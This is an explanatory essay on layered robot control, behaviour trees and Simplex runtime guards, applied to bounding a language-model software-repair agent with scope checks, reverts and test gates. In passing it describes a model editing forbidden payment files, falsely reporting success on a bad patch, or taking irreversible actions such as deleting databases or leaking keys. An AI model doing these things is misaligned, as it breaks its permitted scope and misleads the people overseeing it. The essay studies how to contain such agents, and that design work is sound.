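A fixed pipeline fails when a fault's cause is somewhere its designer didn't foresee, while a self-directed agent fails when it stops too early or loses track of a restriction. Supporters of layered control think one system can avoid both problems if the model only plans and simpler code handles routine steps and constant checks.

Researchers first built mobile robots that planned everything in advance, then ones that planned nothing, and by the mid-1990s many had settled on three layers. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) gives the history and the reasoning. Gat had a stake in the design, having built several of these robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), but is open about its weak points.

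### Robots that planned everything first

Until about 1985, most researchers divided a robot's control program into three parts that ran one after another, a design called sense-plan-act. The first part turned sonar or camera readings into a world model, a stored description of the robot's surroundings. The second used this model to plan how to reach a goal, and the third carried out the plan. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, noted that such planners usually worked out the entire plan before the robot acted.

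Information flowed in one direction, from sensors to model to plan to motors. The planner made all the difficult decisions, so researchers concentrated on planning and treated execution as easy, like running a finished program.

Gat describes two ways this went wrong. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If somebody closes a door while a robot spends a minute planning a route through it, the finished plan will rely on an outdated model of the building.

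The other problem was that a step could have an unexpected result, and the robot would then carry out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. If it turned left one door too early, the later instructions could take it further from its goal. Gat calls one consequence "running researcher syndrome", because researchers had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considered an unchecked plan acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings, but not for more intelligent agents in unconstrained ones. Agentless checks only part of its plan. It tests its patches at the end, but it doesn't choose different files if all the patches fail. That is fine when the first choice of files is nearly always right.

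### Robots that planned nothing

In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT introduced the subsumption architecture. He wanted robots that could work on their own for long periods in places not built for them. A subsumption robot has a set of small programs called behaviours, and no plan. Each behaviour connects sensors to motors for one job, such as avoiding obstacles.

The designer adds more complex behaviours on top of simpler ones. A higher behaviour takes control by replacing a signal inside a lower one. For example, a wandering behaviour might send the wheels a signal to go straight, and a behaviour for finding soda cans could replace it with a signal to turn towards a can.

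These robots were fast because they didn't stop to plan. Gat recalls them "zipping around the lab" while sense-plan-act robots were still computing. The most ambitious was Herbert, which looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes Herbert's over 40 behaviours running on 24 processors, with a laser rangefinder to locate the cans and a compass to help the robot get home. According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities.

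Gat suspects that subsumption had no good way to manage complexity, and quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried to use it. Higher behaviours interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour could force the designer to rework the whole controller. Hartley also found that very similar situations could mean different things. A robot that sees a can in front of it may have just found the can or just put it down, and it can't tell which without remembering what it was doing.

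Two robots at JPL were much more reliable, and both ran dozens of trials without failing. Tooth, about the size of a shoebox, collected foam coffee cups and carried them to a light bulb. It had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. A year later, Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Both robots' programs also had layers, but a higher layer sent input or advice to a lower one instead of overwriting its signals.

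The comparison is imperfect because Herbert had the harder job of finding cans by vision. Tooth and Rocky III also had a serious limitation. Each could do only one task, and giving it a different one meant rewriting its control program.

### Three layers sorted by what they store

Around 1991, three groups found similar solutions to this problem more or less independently. Each put a third component between fast feedback control and a slow planner. Firby had described the earliest version in a 1989 thesis. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, reported "a surprising consensus" on three layers, though only among the small community that applied artificial intelligence to robots.

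Gat calls the layers the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The controller runs feedback loops that connect sensors to motors. To follow a wall, for instance, it measures the distance to the wall with sonar, adjusts the steering and measures again. It has a library of such behaviours but doesn't select which to use.

The sequencer makes that decision. It switches behaviours on and off and supplies their settings, such as the direction of travel. The deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route. All three layers run at the same time, so the robot can keep moving and avoiding obstacles while the deliberator computes.

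Gat explains why there are three layers in terms of internal state, the information a program stores about the world. Stored information goes out of date, which ruined the plans of sense-plan-act robots. But a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors, which can be wrong. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall seems to disappear. A robot that remembers detecting the wall a moment ago can conclude that it's probably still there.

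Gat therefore sorts algorithms by what they store. The table shows the resulting categories, along with the cycle times that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues report for their three-layer architecture, 3T, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997).

| Layer | What it stores | Typical work | Cycle time in 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nothing, or only briefly | Following walls, avoiding obstacles | Milliseconds |
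| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Choosing the next behaviour, recovering from failures | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Planning routes, allocating resources | Seconds to tens of seconds |

This arrangement keeps the least reliable information furthest from the motors. A wrong prediction in the deliberator produces a poor plan, which the sequencer can drop, but the same mistake in the controller could drive the robot into a wall.

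### Rules for each layer

The controller has the strictest rules. Each round of its calculations has to use a fixed amount of memory and finish within a short, fixed time, because late corrections make steering unstable. It should store as little as possible, apart from what it needs to filter noisy sensor readings. Anything else it stores should expire after a set time, so that wrong information can't affect the robot for long. The sequencer handles sudden changes from one kind of behaviour to another.

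The controller must also follow the rule of cognizant failure: a component may fail, but it must detect the failure so that the sequencer or deliberator can respond. Gat thinks it's impossible to write algorithms that never fail on a real robot, but possible to write ones that almost never miss a failure.

Gat (1992), in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, credits this idea to Firby and explains that several unreliable methods can add up to a reliable one if the robot notices each failure and tries another. Suppose a robot has three ways to pick up a cup, each of which fails 30% of the time, independently. If it detects every failure, all three attempts fail only 2.7% of the time. If it misses one failure in ten, it sometimes drives off without the cup, and the overall failure rate rises to about 6%.

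The sequencer shouldn't do any calculation that takes long compared with how quickly the robot's surroundings change. This usually rules out search (comparing many possible sequences of actions) and predicting how a situation will develop.

The deliberator can use any algorithm, but Gat's 1992 paper cautions that its plans should concern only things the robot can predict. For example, a plan can specify which room to visit next, but it should leave the lower layers to deal with people standing in the corridor.

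Gat tried to enforce the controller's rules with a special programming language, ALFA, but programmers could still break the rules, and the language made some legitimate things harder to write. Gat later recommended ordinary languages and "a little self-discipline" instead. Bonasso and colleagues' 3T had a similar gap, since it could request that a behaviour run at a certain frequency but could not enforce the request. So although the layers were separate programs, some of the rules that defined them were only advisory.

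### How the sequencer chooses the next step

A simple list of behaviours is unreliable because any of them might not have the intended result. Firby's solution was a system called Reactive Action Packages (RAPs). Each package describes one task and includes a test for success, several methods for doing the task, and the conditions under which each method applies.

Bonasso and colleagues give an example in which a robot attaches itself to a spacecraft. The package has the robot approach the site, then attach itself with a magnet if the hull contains iron or a gripper if it doesn't. In both cases the sequencer waits for a signal that the robot has docked. If a method fails, the sequencer can try another. A package can also call other packages, so a designer can build complex procedures from simple ones.

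Gat calls this approach conditional sequencing and compares it to the way people follow instructions. A driver can follow "take the second left" even if a parked van blocks part of the road, because the instruction leaves the driver to deal with the van. A conditional sequencer has ready-made responses to such obstacles and can also manage several tasks at once.

An alternative was to work out the right action for every possible situation in advance. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, called the result a universal plan. It contains every ordinary plan in compact form, and the robot's surroundings determine which part runs. After a surprise, the robot looks up the action for the new situation instead of making a new plan. Behaviour trees, a later design, also keep rechecking conditions to select the next action.

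Gat objects to universal plans for two reasons. A robot often can't tell which situation it is in, especially after something unexpected happens, and a universal plan ignores what the robot has already tried. The second problem would also arise in software repair, where a failing test can look the same after the fifth patch as after the first. A system that remembers the earlier attempts can try something else. A designer could make the number of failed attempts part of the situation, but the plan would then have to cover many more situations.

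Bonasso and colleagues found that a sequencer running packages handles routine jobs well but can't plan far enough ahead to combine them in new ways or divide limited resources between them, so they added a planner. Planning is also easier than in a sense-plan-act robot, because one step in the plan, such as "attach to the site", can stand for a whole family of detailed actions.

### Alfred in the maze

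In 1993 a small cylindrical robot called Alfred competed in a contest held by the AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers. In one event, each robot had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it to a given place. Alfred had a complete map of the maze but not its starting position. It also had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when the pot was nearby.

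Alfred's controller constantly ran a safety routine that slowed the robot when its sonar detected something ahead and stopped it when the object was very close. If an obstacle was only on the left, the controller turned the robot right. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no information for choosing a direction, so it left the decision to the sequencer.

The sequencer's first job was to work out where Alfred was. It turned on a behaviour that drove the robot up to the nearest object. The object could be a wall or just an obstacle, so the sequencer had Alfred follow it for two metres to find out. Once Alfred had found a wall, the robot kept following it, and the sequencer recorded every turn.

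The sonar problem made following a wall difficult. When the wall seemed to vanish, the controller ignored the reading and steered by the robot's last reliable heading. It stopped if Alfred travelled more than two metres without a good reading. This is an example of short-lived state, since the controller relied on its memory of the wall only for a limited distance.

The deliberator compared the recorded turns with the shapes of the walls on the map until only one place matched, which gave Alfred's location. It then planned routes through the maze, and the sequencer used them to search the coffeepot's possible locations one by one and to reach the delivery point.

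Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, and it came second in another, escaping from an office. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. The most sophisticated thing the deliberator did was try every possibility in a small maze. Gat calls its algorithms "trivial and uninteresting" and sees this as an advantage of the architecture, because the lower layers had reduced a messy physical problem to one that a simple planner could solve.

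Even in Alfred, though, the layers weren't completely separate. Under Gat's rules, the collision response belonged in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions by a change in its motor current, and by then the impact had already stressed its drive mechanism. The robot had to back up quickly to relieve the stress, so Gat put the response in the controller.

### Whether the planner or the sequencer is in charge

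3T and ATLANTIS, Gat's architecture, grew out of the same work and have the same three layers. They differ mainly in which layer starts the others.

The planner is the top layer of 3T. Bonasso and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that maintained a space station. A human supervisor listed the items to inspect or repair, and the planner made a plan for the day. It then put each step on the sequencer's agenda and recommended which arm or camera to use.

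The researchers introduced faults while the robot was working. If an attachment point was broken, the sequencer picked another from a list and moved the robot there. Sometimes the new point also gave access to the next item, so the planner removed the next move from its plan. If an arm failed, the sequencer used another one and the planner reassigned the later jobs. After more serious faults, the planner abandoned all the work at a site. After enough of them, it abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

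In ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge. It starts the planner when it needs a plan and can stop the planner early. The planner puts its results in a database, and the sequencer uses them "only as advice". In Kaminka's *Robot Control* lecture slides, the sequencer sends requests for plans up to the deliberator and its choice of behaviour down to the controller, which reports success or failure.

Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, an outdoor robot the size of a large car. Robbie had to reach three places, A, B and C, and started with no map. It planned to visit B first, then A, then C. On the way to A, its cameras detected new obstacles, and the deliberator calculated that C would now be easier to reach next. It advised the sequencer to change the order, which the sequencer did.

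In a more complex simulation, the robot collected rock samples, photographed moving "martians" and had to refuel. The planner calculated that the robot didn't have enough fuel to collect red rocks and get home, so it advised going home first. On the way, the robot met an obstacle that its cameras had missed. The lower layers steered around it without involving the planner.

ATLANTIS can also control a robot with its deliberator removed, so a failure in that layer doesn't disable the layers below it. 3T has a different advantage. Its planner has the whole schedule and can revise later steps when an early one changes. A designer can combine the two approaches to some extent. Gat points out that a package in 3T can query the planner for specific information, and the sequencer in ATLANTIS can request a complete plan.

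A repair agent could follow either pattern. In a 3T design, the model would write a plan and prewritten procedures would carry out each step. In an ATLANTIS design, code would run the repair and call the model for advice as needed. Agentless resembles this second pattern because it also calls the model at set points. But Agentless follows the same route every time, whereas a sequencer can choose another method when one fails.

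### A fault in the trusted layer

The best-known test of these ideas came in May 1999, when NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the program's design. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule. The executive, which did the job of a sequencer, broke each step into commands and monitored the results. A third component diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The spacecraft's existing flight software carried out the commands.

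If a step failed, the executive could try another method or request a repair from the diagnostic component. If neither worked, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan. The test included a simulated fault in which a camera wouldn't switch off. This made the executive's plan fail, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera on.

The team had worried about the planner before the flight because it sometimes ran out of time without finding a plan. They tested it with 88 different starting conditions, estimated that it would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared procedures in case it did. The planner worked during the flight, but the executive froze. On the morning of 18 May, less than a day into the test, the team noticed that the executive hadn't sent the command to turn off the spacecraft's ion engine.

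Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the fault in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each signalling to the other and then waiting for a signal back. Before waiting, one task checked a counter to see whether a signal had already arrived. The signal came just after the check and just before the wait, so the task waited for a signal that had already come while the other task waited for a reply, and neither could continue. The solution was to prevent any interruption between the check and the wait.

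Over 300 hours of system tests had failed to reveal this fault because it depended on very unlikely timing. Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. But their project was only meant to evaluate the method, and it ended before the team wrote the code that failed in flight.

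Erann Gat, who later took the name Ron Garret, led the work on the executive. In the CoRecursive interview *LISP in Space*, Garret says the team wrote the executive in a special language that was supposed to make this kind of freeze impossible. There was a formal proof of this, but it assumed that programmers used only that language's features. One programmer couldn't get the required result that way and called a lower-level function instead. Garret takes the blame for not making the rule clear.

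Garret was speaking from memory more than 20 years later, and some details of the interview conflict with NASA's papers. Havelund and colleagues describe checking only part of the executive and finding five errors, so any proof probably covered less than Garret remembers. If the explanation is right, the guarantee depended on an advisory rule, and it failed because one person broke that rule without knowing its importance.

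The fault did little harm. A single command, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut down Remote Agent completely, and the flight software remained healthy throughout. The team stopped the test after it met about 70% of its objectives. They found the cause the same day and wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the team considered it safe to continue without a fix. Three days after the failure, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour test and met the remaining objectives.

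We can't estimate from one flight how often such faults occur, but it shows that moving decisions from a planner into simpler, prewritten code doesn't automatically make them safe. An executive that manages several tasks and recovers from failures is itself a complicated program. A repair harness that ran several agents at once would be too, so its designers would need to test the code between the model and the tools as thoroughly as they tested the model.

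### What the robot designs claim about bounding a planner

The robotics papers make a narrower claim about planners than supporters of fixed workflows might like. Gat's 1992 paper concludes that plans should "guide, not control" a robot's actions, which limits the planner's authority over the robot but not how the planner makes its plans. Bonasso and colleagues give the planner more authority by putting its tasks straight onto the sequencer's agenda.

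In both designs, the planner can use only the abilities that the lower layers already have. A 3T planner must match each task to a package in the library. In the rock-collecting simulation, the planner could supply a destination to the navigation code but couldn't change how the robot steered. Gat later replaced this planner with a completely different one without having to change anything else in the system. In software repair, the same limit would let a model request any available procedure, such as running the tests, but not invent a new way of running them.

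The papers also support acceptance bounds, since every package has a test for success, and budget bounds, since the sequencer can end an action that takes too long. They give much less support to a fixed order of steps. Roboticists introduced the sequencer because fixed lists of actions kept failing, and a good sequencer chooses its next step based on what just happened.

A layered agent might repair the pagination error as follows. The model plans to reproduce the fault, find the code responsible and patch it. A prewritten procedure applies the first patch and runs all the tests. The spreadsheet export breaks, so the procedure undoes the patch and reports which test failed. The model then changes its plan and looks at every place that uses the catalogue function. Throughout the repair, a separate check blocks any edit outside the project. The model can change its plan, but it can't skip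 the tests or leave a bad patch in place.

This is the strongest version of the case for layers. Prometheus already works somewhat like this, with code choosing the steps and the model choosing tools within them.

The evidence from robots is weaker than the consensus suggests. By 1998, Gat counted at least half a dozen robots with some version of the architecture, but their own builders had done most of the assessment. Two of the robots that Bonasso and colleagues describe, one that recognised people and one that picked up trash, didn't use a planner at all, so they are good evidence for the lower two layers but not for how best to bound a planner. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp also warn that robot experiments are hard to reproduce, which makes architectures difficult to compare. They mention Soar, a system that combined planning and reaction without separate layers, as a notable exception to the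 trend.

The papers restrict the planner because it was slow and worked with incomplete information, so a robot that waited for it or trusted it completely would hit things. The restrictions weren't meant to contain a planner that might ignore its instructions or cheat on a test, which is a reason a software team might have.

Gat says the architecture's rules come from experience of which algorithms worked on robots in the places where they had to operate, not from any fundamental theory. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Gat accepts that if they changed slowly enough, or if somebody built a fast enough planner, the controller could contain the planner, which would essentially be the old sense-plan-act design. Gat rejected this in 1998 because nobody had built a planner fast enough for realistic environments. A project's source code usually stays the same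 while a model decides what to do next, so this obstacle may not exist in many software repairs.

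## Behaviour trees and runtime guards: what a fixed structure can guarantee

Gat's rules for three-layer robots come without proofs, but behaviour trees and runtime guards have them. A behaviour tree is a fixed arrangement of conditions and actions that a program rechecks at short intervals to select what a robot does next. A runtime guard is a simple, trusted component that monitors a complex one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. A language model could work inside either, but the proofs depend on assumptions about each part, and a model call meets only some of those assumptions.

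### How a behaviour tree runs

Game developers invented behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. *Halo* uses them, according to *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020), and so does the navigation software of ROS, the main open-source platform for robots. The standard introduction is Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017).

The program sends a signal called a tick to the top of the tree at a regular rate, perhaps ten times a second. The tick travels down the branches, and each node it reaches returns success, failure, or running (still working) to the node above. A node that receives no tick does nothing, so an action stops once ticks no longer reach it.

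The nodes at the ends of the branches do the work. A condition node checks a fact, such as whether the robot is holding a ball, and immediately returns success or failure. An action node carries out a command and may return running for many ticks. The nodes higher up determine where each tick goes:

- A sequence ticks its children from left to right until one returns failure or running, and then returns that status itself. It succeeds only if every child succeeds.
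- A fallback ticks its children from left to right until one returns success or running. It fails only if every child fails.

Behaviour trees also have parallel nodes, which tick all their children at once, and decorators, which change the rules for a single child. A decorator might limit an action to three failed attempts or 60 seconds.

In one of the textbook's examples, a robot has to find a ball, approach it, pick it up and carry it to a bin. Each step is a fallback that checks a condition and runs an action if the condition fails. For example, if the ball isn't close, the robot approaches it. While the robot is driving to the bin, somebody takes the ball out of its gripper and throws it on the floor ahead. At the next tick, the "ball close" condition fails, so the tick goes to the approach action and doesn't reach the action that drives to the bin. The robot approaches the ball again,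 although nobody wrote a rule about losing it on the way.

### Trees and state machines

The older way to switch between tasks is a finite-state machine, a set of states and a list of transitions between them. To react to unexpected events, it needs a transition out of every state in which one could happen. If any of n states can follow any other, the designer has to maintain n(n−1) transitions, which is 20 for five states and 90 for ten.

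Colledanchise and Ögren compare these transitions to the "go to" statement in early programming languages, which jumped to another part of the program without returning. A node in a behaviour tree works more like a function call, because it always returns control to the node above. A designer can therefore replace one action with a subtree without changing the rest of the tree.

State machines and behaviour trees can reproduce each other's behaviour, but trees are easier to change. Rechecking every condition in a tree can use a lot of resources, though, and in a predictable place, such as a closed production line, a plain list of steps works just as well. Nodes with memory suit such cases because they don't tick a child again after it has succeeded. A tree made only of these nodes is close to a fixed workflow, and it doesn't detect when something undoes an earlier step.

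Source code is more predictable than an office floor, so the case for constant rechecking is weaker. But a repair agent often undoes its own earlier work, for example when a patch for one fault breaks a test that used to pass.

### A repair tree through three ticks

Suppose an agent has to fix the pagination error without touching the payment code. A small tree for this job is a sequence of two fallbacks:

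1. Scope respected? Otherwise, revert.
2. Tests pass? Otherwise, have the model write a patch.

The scope condition checks the changed files against a list of permitted files, which excludes the payment code and the existing tests. The revert action restores the last saved version of the project. The tests include one that reproduces the fault. Only the action node that writes a patch uses the language model.

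At the first tick nothing has changed, so the scope condition succeeds. The pagination test fails, so the tick reaches the model. The model starts on a patch, and its node returns `running`.

By the second tick, the model has edited the catalogue function and a file in the payment code, so the scope condition fails and the revert action starts. The revert action returns "running", so the tick doesn't reach the model's node, and the harness cancels that node's call.

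By the third tick, the old files have been restored. The scope condition succeeds, the pagination test fails again, and the model starts a new patch. If the new patch changes only permitted files and passes the tests, both conditions will be true on a later tick and the tree will return success.

The tree controls which node receives each tick and fixes the order of the checks, so the model can't skip one. Within its own node, the model can still run a complete agent loop that searches, edits and runs code in any order.

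This small tree would need some changes in practice. A test suite that takes ten minutes can't run at every tick, so the harness would have to store the result and rerun the tests only after a file changes. The tree also has no record of earlier attempts, so the model could make the same forbidden edit after every revert. Gat objected to universal plans for the same reason. A decorator could stop the run after three reverts, and the harness could give the model the reason for the last one.

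### When a tree is sure to finish

To prove properties of behaviour trees, Colledanchise and Ögren describe the robot and its surroundings as a state x, a list of numbers. Each tree has a function f that gives the next state, so x at step k+1 equals f(x) at step k. A second function gives the status that the tree returns in each state, which divides all possible states into a success region S, a failure region F and a running region R.

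A tree is "finite time successful" if there is a time limit τ and a set of starting states R′ within R such that, from any start in R′, the state reaches S within time τ and stays in R′ until then. R′ is the tree's region of attraction.

A sequence of two such trees, whose regions are numbered 1 and 2, is also finite time successful if S₁ = R₂′ ∪ S₂, where ∪ denotes the union of two sets. This condition means that the second tree can finish from any state in which the first has succeeded, and that it does not undo that success along the way. The sequence's time limit is τ₁ + τ₂. For example, if a robot is sure to finish opening a door and sure to finish driving through an open one, it is sure to finish the sequence, unless it can bump the door shut while driving.

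For a fallback, the backup tree must end in a state from which the preferred tree can finish (S₂ ⊂ R₁′). The preferred tree must also be able to finish from every state in which it runs. The fallback's time limit is again the sum of the two trees' limits.

The textbook applies this to a humanoid robot that has to walk home. If it can't walk because it is sitting, it stands up, and if it can't stand up because it is lying down, it sits up first. The limits for the three actions are 10, 4 and 10 seconds, so the robot gets home within 24 seconds from any starting position. (The limit for walking contains a slip, since half a metre at 0.1 metres per second takes five seconds, but 24 seconds is still a valid upper limit.)

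### A guard in first place

The book also gives a result about safety. It defines a tree as safe for a set of starting states I if no run that starts in I ever enters O, a region of forbidden states.

A guard at the front of a sequence must also protect against the tree that follows it, so it needs a margin, d. The guard must be sure to finish, and I must contain every reachable state within distance d of its success region. If the next tree always moves the state by less than d in one step, the whole sequence is safe. The next tree has control only while the state is in the guard's success region, so its first step out of that region lands in I, where the guard takes over.

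The book's example is a robot that must not run out of battery. It can be up to 100 units from its charging station, and driving one unit uses 0.1% of the battery, so the longest trip home uses 10%. The guard takes over when the battery falls to 20%. The other tree can do anything that changes the state by less than five units in one step. The battery can therefore be no lower than about 15% when the guard takes over, and the robot gets home with at least about 5% left. If the robot could go further than 100 units from the station, the guarantee would no longer hold.

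The guard charges the battery to 100% before returning control. If charging stopped just above 20%, the robot would keep switching between charging and working, a problem called chattering.

This result is promising for language models because it assumes so little about the second tree. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) extended it to an unreliable learned component. The paper's tree has a safety guard first, then a time check, then the learned component. If the learned component takes too long, a trusted, hand-designed method replaces it.

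The whole tree is provably safe and sure to finish. Its time limit is the sum of the limits for the guard and the trusted method, plus the time allowed for the learned component. The proof holds however poor the learned component is, as long as its steps are small enough. It also requires that the trusted method always finish from wherever the guard leaves the system, and that the guard not keep interrupting it.

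### Which assumptions a model call meets

Colledanchise and Ögren call the assumption that every action is finite time successful "fairly strong", since even a robot's grasp can be unreliable. The table applies the main assumptions to an action node that calls a language model to write a patch.

| Assumption | The model call alone | With ordinary code around it |
|---|---|---|
| The node returns the right status | No, the model can report success on a bad patch | Partly, if code sets the status from test results |
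| It succeeds within a time limit | No | No, a timeout can end the call but only as a failure |
| It doesn't undo earlier successes | No | Partly, since rechecking finds the damage afterwards |
| Each step makes a limited change | No, one command can delete the project | Yes, if the model works in an isolated copy |

A harness can therefore meet the assumptions of the safety result much more easily than those of the completion results. Sprague and Ögren's method for guaranteeing completion needs a trusted fallback that always reaches the goal, and if we had one for software faults, we wouldn't need the model. A designer can instead choose a weaker goal, which is met if either the fault is gone or the original code is intact and a person has a report. Reverting the code and reporting to a person is simple enough to be a trusted fallback for that goal.

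Limiting the size of a step also means something different in software. A robot that moves a centimetre is still roughly where it was, but changing one character in a program can expose every customer's address. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor measure of a step's size, and it is better to limit what the changed program can affect before it passes its checks.

An experiment with an older model shows the difference between the two kinds of guarantee. O'Brien and Sims (2025), in *Exploring GPT-4 for Robotic Agent Strategy with Real-Time State Feedback*, had GPT-4 choose a humanoid robot's next task every two seconds inside a tree-like framework. Whenever the robot fell, a separate, higher-priority module took over, regardless of what the model chose. They pushed the robot over while it was approaching a ball, and in all ten simulated runs it got up and reached the ball. But how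 often the robot scored depended on a small change in the model's instructions. It scored in nine of ten runs with the phrase "playing soccer" and in only two of ten with "play soccer".

A designer can estimate the odds of success even when an action can fail. If attempts are independent, an action that succeeds with probability p succeeds within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) applies this formula to a robot that has to insert two strawberries, where each attempt to insert one succeeds 30% of the time. Allowing three attempts raises the probability to 66% per strawberry. The estimated probability of completing the whole task is about 34% with two strawberries and about 6% with six.

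These estimates assume that the robot detects its own failures, as Gat's rule of cognizant failure requires. According to the same paper, a false report of failure wastes at most the remaining retries, while the harm from a false success is "bounded by nothing", because the tree moves on as if the step had worked. The paper's verifier therefore returns failure when it cannot determine whether the step worked. A repair harness could also return failure when a test run crashes or gives an unclear result.

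### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known runtime guard is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has a complex, high-performance controller, a simple, verified controller, and a switch between them.

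In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A simple check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

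The switch often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct in this way, but it can check whether the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second controller based on the one in the older 747.

The states from which the simple controller can recover form the recoverable set. Engineers often approximate it as

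{x : V(x) ≤ c}, with V(x) = xᵀPx.

Here x is a column of numbers that describes how far the system is from where it should be, and xᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. P is a symmetric table of numbers, chosen so that V(x) is positive for every x except zero. V(x) measures the overall deviation as a single number, and c is the largest deviation allowed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that V must always decrease while the simple controller is in control. A system that starts inside the set then stays inside it. The designer also has to make c small enough that the set contains no unsafe state.

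Suppose a robot is y metres to the left of its path and pointing θ radians to the left of it, with V = y² + yθ + 4θ² and c = 1. If the robot is half a metre off the path, V is 0.76 when it points 0.3 radians further away and 0.46 when it points back towards the path by the same angle. If it is one metre off and pointing away by that angle, V is 1.66, which is above c, so it is too late to rely on the simple controller.

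The switch therefore has to act before the system reaches the edge of the set. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how often the switch checks it. This margin serves the same purpose as d in the behaviour tree. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time before the switch hands control back, so that the system can settle.

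A guard like this needs little computing power. Jäger and colleagues tested one on a path-following robot whose main controller had learned by imitation, and each switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. The main drawback is that if engineers underestimate the recoverable set, the guard interrupts the better controller unnecessarily. The researchers reduce this problem by using several simple controllers and calculating the set for the robot's current situation.

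For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the switch fails.

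### Reverting to a known good commit

In software repair, the closest equivalent to the simple controller is a revert to a known good commit (a saved version of the project's files). The model is the complex controller, and the harness is the switch. No formula gives the recoverable set, but a state belongs to it if the revert can undo everything the agent has changed, and if the agent can't alter the saved version or the code that restores it.

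For ordinary edits, this is easier than controlling a robot because a bad patch has no momentum to counteract, and reverting it tomorrow works as well as reverting it now. The harness can let the agent make bad edits for an hour and then revert them.

Other actions can't be reverted. An agent with broad permissions could email customers, publish a faulty release that other people download, or send a secret key to an outside server. It could delete files that nobody had committed, or overwrite the only copy of the project's history. Deleting a live database is only partly reversible, since a backup doesn't include changes made after it was created.

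A single command can do any of these things, so a guard has no margin in which to detect the danger and step in. A robot has that margin because it can travel only so far between two checks. A repair harness has to create its own by giving the agent an isolated copy of the project, with no passwords for live systems and no open network access. Any command that affects the outside world then needs a check before it runs.

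Reverting also achieves less than switching controllers does in Simplex. The 777's second controller can still fly the aircraft, but a reverted project still contains the reported fault. If the fault is a display error, leaving it in place does no further harm. If it is a security hole that attackers are already using, turning off the affected feature might be a safer fallback.

The check on the result is weaker too. One pass through a list shows for certain whether it is sorted, but a wrong patch can pass every test, as many did in the AI Cyber Challenge study. A guard that runs the tests and reverts any patch that fails can therefore guarantee only that the patches the project keeps have passed the tests, not that they are correct.

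### When a model writes the tree

Writing a new behaviour tree for every job takes time and expertise, so several robotics projects in 2026 had a language model write the tree and then used ordinary code to check it before the robot ran it.

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) reports the most detailed results. The model, running in Claude Code, first requested a description of the robot that listed its skills, each skill's inputs and the node types it accepted. In some runs the model also received templates for common patterns, such as searching one place and then another. The robot's software accepted a tree only if its format was valid and every node and input matched the description. If the check failed, the model received the errors and could try again up to five times.

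The researchers gave two models the same 110 simulated tasks, such as finding bread in a kitchen and bringing it back.

| Model | Templates | Trees that passed the check | Passed but failed the task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 110 | 9 | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 4 | 106 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 105 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 101 | 10 | 91 |

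The check ensured that every tree that ran used real skills with inputs of the right type. But when Gemma, the smaller model, had no templates, nearly half of its trees that passed the check still failed. The templates helped far more than the check did, which suggests that tested fragments can be more useful to a weaker model than a list of what it is allowed to do.

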